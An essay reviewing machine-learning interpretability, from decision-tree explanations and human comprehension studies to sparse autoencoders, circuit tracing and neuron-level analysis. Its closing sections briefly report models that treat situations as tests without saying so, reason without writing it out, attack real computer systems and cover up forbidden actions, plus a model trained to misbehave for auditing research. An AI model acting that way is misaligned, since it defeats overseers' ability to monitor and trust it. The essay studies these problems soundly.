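*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three properties that other writers had lumped together. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that the procedure will always arrive at the same solution.

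The bank's rule is both simulatable and decomposable. The toy loan network is simulatable, because anyone with a calculator can reach the score of 0.52, but it isn't decomposable, because nobody has an intuitive explanation of unit h2. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats every simulatable model as decomposable too, which can't be right if simulating a model only means doing the arithmetic. A bank model with ten thousand readable rules is decomposable but not simulatable, because each rule makes sense alone but no clerk could keep them all in mind.

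Lipton concludes that rule systems, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable. (A *linear model* adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.) An unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The toy network takes about a dozen steps of arithmetic, while a clerk checking ten thousand rules in order until one applied might need days.

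The answer also depends on how much of the model a person has to follow. Lipton suggests that simulatability could refer either to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single decision. A balanced tree of yes-or-no tests with 1,024 possible endings contains 1,023 tests, but only ten of them are applied to any one applicant. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's case for symbolic traces relies on a person having to follow only the steps behind a single decision.

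Even a decomposable model can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts who will catch flu. The weight on vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads a positive weight as the effect of the vaccine might wrongly conclude that it raises the risk of flu.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure simulatability, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out. That study measured it as the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly. More often, researchers constrain the model instead of testing people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show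 that anyone can follow the trees.

### Tests that make no difference

A trace can also contain steps that had no bearing on the outcome. To identify them, computer scientists use the idea of a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts about the input that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. For a model M and an input x, a set of facts S is a sufficient reason if

M(x′) = M(x) for every input x′ that shares the facts in S

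In the original loan case, an income below 30,000 and a debt ratio above 0.4 are together a sufficient reason for refusal, but neither is sufficient alone. The complete application is also always a sufficient reason, so the informative reasons are those that would no longer be sufficient if any part were removed.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show that the path through a tree often fails this standard. Their main example is an abstract formula, restated here as a loan policy. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000 and a debt ratio of 0.4 or less. It also approves anyone with five years in the same job and savings worth three months' payments. A decision tree for this policy has seven paths.

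| Path | Income high enough? | Debt ratio low enough? | Five years in job? | Savings? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | not tested | not tested | approve |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 4 | yes | no | no | not tested | refuse |
| 5 | no | not tested | yes | yes | approve |
| 6 | no | not tested | yes | no | refuse |
| 7 | no | not tested | no | not tested | refuse |

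An applicant with an income of 32,000, a debt ratio of 0.45, six years in the same job and enough savings follows path 2. The trace has four lines, but only the last two affect the decision. Every path to a refusal requires either too little time in the job or too little in savings, so this applicant would have got the loan at any income and any level of debt. Someone who read all four lines might wrongly think that the income had made up for the debts.

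The tree itself has no unnecessary tests, because removing any of them would make it give somebody the wrong result. But a tree has to test facts in some order, and the early tests appear even in traces where they are irrelevant. If the policy had ten such pairs of conditions instead of two, a trace could run to twenty lines when two would be enough.

A trace can also leave out a sufficient reason. An applicant who meets all four conditions follows path 1, so the trace doesn't mention the job or the savings, though these would have been enough. The trace would therefore wrongly suggest that a larger debt would put the loan at risk.

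Izza and colleagues used two tree-learning programs on 80 public data sets. With the first, which they limited to a depth of six, an average of 32.1 per cent of paths contained at least one redundant test. With the second, which usually grew deeper trees, the average was 46.9 per cent. In the shallower tree for one data set of lending records with nine features, 73 per cent of paths contained at least one redundant test. On average, a quarter of the tests on those paths were redundant.

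Removing redundant tests took a computer a fraction of a second per tree on average. It takes each test on the path in turn and drops it if the remaining facts still block every path to the opposite decision. The shortened explanation is exactly true of the tree, but a second program has to produce it. The original trace accurately records what happened, but readers can still mistake a step for a reason, as they could with the age condition in MYCIN's rule 535.

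### The cost of finding the shortest reason

Dropping tests one by one produces a reason that can't be cut further, but a different set of facts might be shorter. In another of Izza and colleagues' trees, one decision has such a reason with two facts and another with three. Finding the shortest reason is much harder, and how hard depends on the kind of model.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose that one kind of model is more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions take less computation to answer. They proved results for decision trees, linear models and *multilayer networks*, which are neural networks with at least one layer between input and output, like the toy network.

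| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these facts would get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

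"Fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a method for the NP-complete or coNP-complete problems that is fast in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. They think the #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

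Multilayer networks come last or joint last on every question, which fits the usual view that they are the least interpretable. Surprisingly, linear models beat decision trees in the third row. Izza and colleagues recall that the statistician Leo Breiman had given trees "an A+" for interpretability.

Finding a shortest reason for a decision is easy with a linear model, such as this invented points system. A bank gives 5 points for five years in the same job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a phone contract, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. If an applicant has all four, a computer can find a shortest reason for the approval by taking the facts in order of their points, highest first, until the rest can't change the result. The job alone gives 5 points, which is too few if everything else is missing. The job and the savings give 8, so those two facts are enough. The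 facts in a tree can't be ranked this way, because a fact can be decisive on one branch and irrelevant on another, and the computer may have to try a great many combinations.

The last question in the table is easier to answer for a tree than for a linear model. A bank might want to know how many of the possible applicants with savings and a steady job it would approve. With a tree, a computer can add up the answers from the ends of the branches. An exact count for a linear model is in the same class of difficulty as one for a multilayer network, although Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly approximate the count for the linear model and probably can't for the network. They conclude that neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall.

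They also found that the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder to compute for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the precision of the weights is restricted and an unproven assumption about complexity classes holds.

These theorems describe how the computation grows in the worst case, so they have little bearing on small models. For a tree that uses ten facts, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions concern people. Their results apply to people only if shorter reasons are easier to follow. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls this a well-established principle, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it extends the questions to models that combine many smaller ones. But a theorem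 about computers can't confirm that readers find shorter reasons easier to follow.

### What people can do with rules

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, borrowed a method from schools, where children read a passage and answer questions about it. They gave people a short logic program to study and then asked what followed from it. One of their illustrations, put into words, is:

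*X is p of Y if X is p1 of someone who is p1 of Y. X is p1 of Y if X is the father or the mother of Y. John is the father of Mary. Mary is the mother of Harry. Is John p of Harry?*

Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy of people's answers to questions about it after a brief look. In their first experiment, comprehensibility depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained anonymous names, such as *p1* for "parent" and *p* for "grandparent". McDermott's renaming exercise had made a similar point without participants.

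Their second experiment tested a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988. A *weak* learning program makes better predictions as it receives more data. A *strong* one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An *ultra-strong* one also teaches people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. Only the ultra-strong standard requires evidence that the symbols are useful to readers.

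Muggleton and colleagues used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. People could not work out a relational concept from the examples on their own, but they could apply Metagol's definition of it correctly. This is good evidence that symbolic explanations can give people an ability they would otherwise lack. But the evidence concerns concepts that are hard to discover and easy to use once stated, and not every useful model will be like that. The definition was also correct, so the result doesn't show that participants would have noticed a wrong one.

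Layout also affects how easily people can follow a symbolic model. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave people problems to solve with each of these three formats and recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. According to Muggleton and colleagues, decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and most people found them easiest to use. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, so a reader can look up a case without following a series of branches.

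Participants in the same study answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger, although the effect was weaker in some parts. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) notes that the study doesn't report whether participants knew anything about the subjects of the models. Not knowing the subject might explain some of the difficulty.

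Lakkaraju and colleagues found a similar effect of format in 2016. In a *decision list*, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did, so a reader has to remember which rules have already failed. In a *decision set*, each rule stands alone. People who had to describe a category in writing were three times as accurate with a decision set, and they wrote less and finished sooner.

### When an explanation makes people worse

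Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, looked for cases where symbolic explanations are harmful. They invented the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different, so that people wouldn't play it from habit. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory holds one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

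A program called MIPlain learned a winning strategy as logical rules, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. The rules depend on *pairs*. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs. To win in three moves, the player should first create exactly one pair. After the opponent blocks it, the player must be able to use the two-move rule.

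Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online. Everyone answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more questions. During training, everyone saw the correct answers, but only one of the two groups also saw MIPlain's explanations. The researchers compared the 58 people whose scores on the first 15 questions were close to average, with 29 in each group.

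The explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference about 3 times in 100). They made no detectable difference to wins in one move. For wins in three moves, the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005). The three-move explanation was correct and used the same familiar terms as the two-move explanation.

Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window* with two limits to explain this pattern. An explanation is harmful if its rules are too complicated to learn, because people pick up only part of the strategy. It doesn't help if applying the rules takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saves no effort, because a player can already see a winning move. The two-move rule does save effort, because the player counts pairs instead of looking ahead through the opponent's replies. The three-move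 rule also saves effort, but it is too complicated to learn.

The first limit comes from a formula for the number of possible sets of rules that a learner has to search:

B = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of rules, *m* the number of templates for a rule, *p* the number of basic terms and *j* the maximum number of conditions in a rule. For the Island Game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules allow 1,024 possibilities, and four allow about a million. Winning in three moves takes seven rules written out in full, which allow about 34 billion possibilities. Ai and colleagues estimated that their online participants could manage about two rules and a group of students about four.

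These limits are based on how much of the strategy people could put into words afterwards, in the same experiments that the limits are supposed to explain. The account fits the results but still needs testing on new games and new people. The other evidence is also thin. Only 13 students took part, and the comparison of scores, which included only nine of them, showed no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent benefit or harm, perhaps because many adults already played well and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

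### Short rules and convincing rules

People may also find a rule convincing for reasons unrelated to how well they can use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if people are likely to accept it. The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not plausible, because it contradicts everyday experience of the weather.

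In the first experiment, online workers from the United States, Britain and Canada compared a shorter rule with a longer one and chose the more plausible. They gave 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs, and the two rules in a pair generally covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible if it smelled of anise, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and brown spores.

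| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

A positive number means that people preferred the longer rule. They never showed a significant preference for the shorter one, and on two subjects they clearly preferred the longer one. Some of them may have misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" isn't only for people who are both, and a reader who takes a rule that way will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases. When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened out people who made this mistake, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

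In a third experiment, participants were also told, for the film rules, how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They favoured rules with a higher success rate, but the number of films had no detectable effect on their preferences. This is more worrying for anyone who expects readers to check rules, because the number of films affects how strong the evidence is. A rule that is right about 518 films out of 995 has much stronger evidence than one that is right about 29 out of 55, though both success rates are between 52 and 53 per cent.

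Experts can also find short rules unconvincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko, in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The doctors preferred a statistical model that listed the weight of every symptom for and against a diagnosis. In Allahyari and Lavesson's study of 100 students, participants rated larger models as easier to understand when the subject was employment, which they were likely to know about, but preferred smaller models when it was contact lenses.

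A bank that wanted people to like its explanations might therefore keep the redundant lines in the trace. The applicant on path 2 would get four reasons instead of two and might well find them more persuasive, but would learn less about why the bank approved the loan.

### The human window

Michie's earlier idea of the *human window* helps to make sense of these findings. The window is the range of programs that people can follow because they demand neither too much memory nor too much calculation. A chess program that stored the best move for every position in an endgame would hardly have to calculate anything, but nobody could memorise its table. A program that contained only the rules of chess and searched through millions of continuations would have short instructions, but carrying them out would take more calculation than any person could manage.

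Both extremes can consist entirely of symbols with familiar meanings. Ai and colleagues mention early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames from carefully chosen features of the board. The trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

The bank's original rule is almost certainly inside the window, since a reader only has to remember two limits and make two comparisons. A twenty-line trace puts more strain on memory, and removing redundant tests reduces that strain. A well-chosen term can reduce the calculation a reader has to do, as "pair" did in the Island Game. Anonymous names probably increase the effort, because the reader has to work out and remember what each one stands for.

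The window also separates two tasks that the third premise treats as one. An applicant needs to follow only one trace, but an auditor may need to know whether any combination of the bank's rules wrongly refuses people, which can't be determined from a single trace. A computer can answer many such questions quickly for a single decision tree, but the auditor then relies on another program's result, as a mathematician does with a proof that Lean has checked.

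The experiments provide much better evidence that people can follow short symbolic models than that they can check them. People applied Metagol's definition successfully when it was correct, but they judged the film rules with little regard for how much evidence supported them. Testing whether an explanation helps someone reject bad advice from an AI system would require experiments where the advice is sometimes wrong.

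The window also differs from person to person. The students who played the Island Game could describe more of the strategy than the online participants could, and a loan officer who reads traces every day will manage longer ones than an applicant who sees only one. Stan and colleagues found that rules and decision trees are still the most common form of explanation in research on symbolic methods for deep learning. Rules and trees short enough for the researchers to follow may still be far too long for the people who receive them.

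## What can be read from a neural network

People can follow short rules, but according to the contrast claim they can't follow a neural network, because its numbers don't correspond to concepts they have names for. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, look for familiar concepts in those numbers. They have found many, but nobody yet has a complete account of how a large model works.

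### More features than units

A network often represents one concept as a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This is called *distributed representation*, and it isn't always a serious obstacle to reading the network. For example, two units could store "horse" as (0.7, 0.7) and "invoice" as (0.7, −0.7). These patterns are at right angles, so anyone who knew them could measure one without interference from the other.

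*Superposition* is harder to deal with. In superposition a network stores more *features*, or properties of its input, than it has units. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose an invented network has to record whether a text mentions horses, invoices or rain. It can fit in all three by placing them 120 degrees apart:

| Text mentions | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
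| horses | 1 | 0 |
| invoices | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The reading for a feature is the total of each activation multiplied by the feature's corresponding number in the table, or zero if that total is negative. A text about horses alone produces the activations (1, 0). The totals are 1 for horses and −0.5 for both invoices and rain, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

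If a text mentions both horses and invoices, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If it mentions all three, the patterns cancel and every reading is zero.

The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, only about 1 per cent of the texts that mention any of them will mention more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, that share rises to 57 per cent. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that a network can avoid losing performance to this interference if its features are rarely active.

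Unit 1 has the same activation, −0.5, for invoices and for rain, so someone who inspects only that unit can't tell which of the two a text mentions. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts *polysemantic*.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* shows which parts of the input mattered to a decision, without identifying any features inside the network. For a photograph, a common method calculates how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's score, and colours the pixels accordingly.

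The toy loan network has only two inputs, so its map is a pair of numbers. For the refused applicant, another 10,000 of income would lower the score by 1.6, and another 0.1 on the debt ratio would raise it by 0.8. Since a score above zero means refusal, both effects are in the direction people would expect.

These slopes apply only to similar applicants. For a customer with an income of 50,000 and a debt ratio of 0.4, unit h1 outputs zero and only h2 affects the score. The map would show that slightly more debt makes refusal less likely. That is true of small changes, but the network would refuse the same customer at a debt ratio of 0.9.

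A further weakness of saliency maps is that they can show which part of a photograph a network used, such as a dog's face, without showing what the network identified that part as. Rudin prints two maps for a picture of a husky, one showing the evidence for "husky" and the other the evidence for "flute", and they look almost the same.

Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several other techniques, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can also give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead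 salmon. An explanation that fits an untrained network equally well is poor evidence about a trained one. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

### Turning a network into a tree

Rule extraction produces a symbolic model that imitates the network. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree from the network's answers. It runs the network on the training examples, picks the test that best separates the "yes" answers from the "no" answers, and repeats this within each branch. Deep in the tree few real examples remain, so TREPAN generates more cases that fit the branch and runs the network on those too. Some of its tests have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which keeps the tree small.

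The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. If a bank's tree has a fidelity of 95 per cent, its verdict differs from the network's for one applicant in twenty. Even when the verdicts match, the tree may give the wrong reason, as the bank's misleading letter did.

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, aim for a tree that is equivalent to the network. Their method follows activations through the layers, turns them and the inputs behind them into branches, and combines the paths for different inputs into one tree. The toy loan network is small enough to show by hand that an exact tree can exist. Each of its units is either at zero or above it, and within each combination the score is a simple sum. With income in tens of thousands as x1 and the debt ratio in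 tenths as x2, the whole network reduces to three lines:

1. If x2 is no greater than x1, approve.
2. Otherwise, if x1 + x2 is above 6, refuse when x1 is below 0.5·x2 + 0.875.
3. Otherwise, refuse when x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.83.

This tree agrees with the network on every possible applicant, so it avoids that problem. But its tests add an income in tens of thousands to a debt ratio in tenths, which nobody in a bank does. So although the tree has a discrete form, its tests still lack shared meaning.

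Size is the other difficulty. Two units allow at most four combinations of zero and non-zero, while a hundred could allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than a million trillion trillion. Seidel and Borghoff's prototype handles ordinary layered networks and image networks, but not recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in. They also point out that the equivalent symbolic model can change as training continues, so a bank that retrained its network would need a new tree.

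### Splitting activations into features

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo superposition. It is a second network that converts the activations *a* of the first into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = max(0, W·a + b)

â = V·f + c

Here *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are numbers that training sets, and *â* is the rebuilt version of *a*. Training minimises

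‖a − â‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an autoencoder has found the three directions for horses, invoices and rain. It turns the activations (1, 0) into the feature list (1, 0, 0), and a person who reads the texts that activate the first feature will see that they all mention horses. For a text about horses and invoices, the same simple reading gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). This identifies the right features but understates their strengths, so it rebuilds only half of the original activations.

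Researchers can test whether a feature has been named correctly by changing its value and observing the model's output. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. A saliency map can't provide this kind of evidence, because it doesn't identify anything inside the network to change.

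The parts of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. If so, an explanation based on named features would omit much of what made the model good at predicting text. Autoencoders have developed since, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool and presents a version that works on averages over a whole turn of conversation.

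### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features doesn't show how the features are connected to each other or to the output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described *circuit tracing*, a method for investigating these connections. The researchers replace parts of a language model with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then graph how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output on one prompt.

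In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to the trace that defenders of symbolic AI want, because it has an intermediate step with a familiar name, and changing that step changes the answer.

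The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model leaves some of the original model's activity unexplained. The method also does not explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on at each point, which is sometimes the most interesting part. People have to group the features and prune the graph to make it readable, whereas the printed trace of a rule needs no such work.

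### Were single units readable all along?

Several researchers now doubt that networks need untangling. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, revisits evidence that helped to establish superposition, including some that Cammarata found. The most famous polysemantic unit, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now blames such cases mainly on flaws in early network designs and on weak tools. A few ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpretable units in the last layer of one image network from almost none to at least 99 per cent, with no change to the training data or the size of the network.

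The change is just as large for language models. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7 per cent of units by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of units have one main job (counting a unit's positive and negative sides separately), another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

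Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by examining both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the model's output. One unit in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, but most of those units stood for related concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also report that units can be described concisely and that people can predict when they will be active.

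Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is correct, a great many of a network's individual numbers would correspond to something people can name, and the contrast claim would lose much of its support.

Naming the parts of a network is still far from understanding how they work together. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes very small networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Hilton's standard for understanding is much stricter than describing each unit, and nobody has come close to meeting it for a model with billions of parameters.

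### Translating activations into text

Language models can also describe activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives a list of activations and describes them in ordinary language. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

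The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models in the study. They mentioned, for example, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In another experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the descriptions did better than those without.

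The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. Suppose the activations show that the user is a nurse, and the description is "a nurse from Leeds". If the second copy ignores the word "Leeds", the invented detail doesn't worsen the match, so training won't remove it. A fluent sentence can therefore mix true and false claims about the network, and the reader can't tell which are which from the sentence alone.

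*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a version that is easier to check. Feng's model receives a direction in another model's activations and writes example texts that should strongly activate that direction. A researcher can run the other model on those texts and measure whether they do. The texts activated 89 per cent of a set of autoencoder features that were not used in training, and the method matched given activations more closely than natural language autoencoders did. But a person still has to decide what the examples have in common. If every example mentions a horse in a meadow, the direction might stand for grass, as the wildlife camera's "horse" did.

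A third approach, the Jacobian lens, builds on the idea behind saliency maps. It measures how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to read off the concepts represented in that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions added so much noise that they spoiled the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas.

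### Variables inside a language model

The methods described so far look for concepts. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked instead for symbol manipulation, and in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* they report finding it in the open model Llama3-70B.

The task is to continue a pattern of arbitrary words. After "lamp river lamp", "sock moon" is followed by "sock", because the first word returns. After "river lamp lamp", "moon sock" is also followed by "sock", because the second word repeats. The real prompts contained two complete examples of the pattern, and the model continued it correctly 95 per cent of the time. Since the words were random, the model could not have relied on which words usually go together.

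Yang and colleagues trace the answer to three groups of *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last word with its role, A if it matches the first word and B if it matches the second. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers fetch the word that currently fills that role. Yang and colleagues compare this last step to following a pointer in a computer's memory, which was also Newell and Simon's model for designation.

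To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of particular heads from one prompt to another. In both prompts above, the example ends in "lamp" and the right answer is "sock". If the heads carried only the words, copying their outputs from the second prompt to the first should make no difference. If they carried the role, the first prompt should now follow the second pattern, and the answer should move from "sock" to "moon". The model's predictions shifted in this way. When the researchers switched off the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero. When they switched off other heads from the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to do as much damage.

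These experiments provide the evidence Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded that symbolic structure causes the behaviour. The structure is only approximate, because the heads' outputs also retain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a problem's subject matter sometimes affects a language model's reasoning, as it does people's.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on a similar task to find out when such mechanisms appear. They estimated the difference between the internal patterns for the two roles, added it to the activations, and counted how often the network's answer changed to the one the other rule would give. The share was near zero after training on 200 examples and 100 per cent after 100,000. The network's design mattered much less, and even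 a plain network with no attention heads reached 100 per cent.

Li and Webb's most important result for trust is that good test results alone cannot show that a network has learned a rule. In some of their training sets each word always filled the same role, so a network could succeed by memorising which words were As and which were Bs. Networks trained this way on a vocabulary of 100 words did well on ordinary tests but failed when the researchers swapped the words' roles. Li and Webb's networks also reproduced only part of the Llama mechanism. They developed heads that identify the rule but applied it by a different numerical operation.

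The contrast claim therefore can't be true as a general statement about what neural networks can contain. A network can learn variables, and those variables can control its answers. But A and B are roles in a puzzle, and finding them took an elaborate study. Nobody has shown that a network assessing a loan would use variables for income and debt. Even if it did, an applicant would receive no trace of them unless somebody built the tools to produce one.

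### Rudin's case for starting with a readable model

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid the need for these methods. Part of her argument is that a perfect explanation makes the original model unnecessary, as the three-line tree for the loan network illustrates.

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate, and Rudin's reply is the more practical half of the case. The main example is a short list of rules that a computer learned from court records in Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

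- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the person has more than three previous offences

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that simple models are commonly about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income, and analysts prepare the data carefully. The proposed explanation is that so many different models usually fit such data almost equally well that at least one is likely to be simple.

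COMPAS is a weak benchmark for simple rules because it is right only about two times in three. The result may reflect the difficulty of predicting arrests more than the merits of simple rules. The argument is also much weaker for photographs, speech and text, where the raw inputs are pixels or word fragments and no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a neural network. For images, Rudin suggests building neural networks around parts or concepts that people recognise.

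Defenders of looking inside networks can also argue that their best results, such as the swap from Texas to California, are partial accounts, so Rudin's logical argument doesn't apply to them. Amodei hopes such knowledge will eventually let developers set limits on the errors a system could make. Their inability to do so now keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses.

Rudin seems to be right that the bank should use a readable model for its loan decisions. Inputs such as income and debt are already meaningful to people, a readable model would probably do as well as a network, and no method for reading networks yet gives an applicant anything as dependable as the readable model's rule. For a task that only a large network can do, people have to choose between using a system they only partly understand and going without one.

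### From full explanation to monitoring

The largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

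Developers have relied on reading what models write, but this text is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers also need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model at the time.

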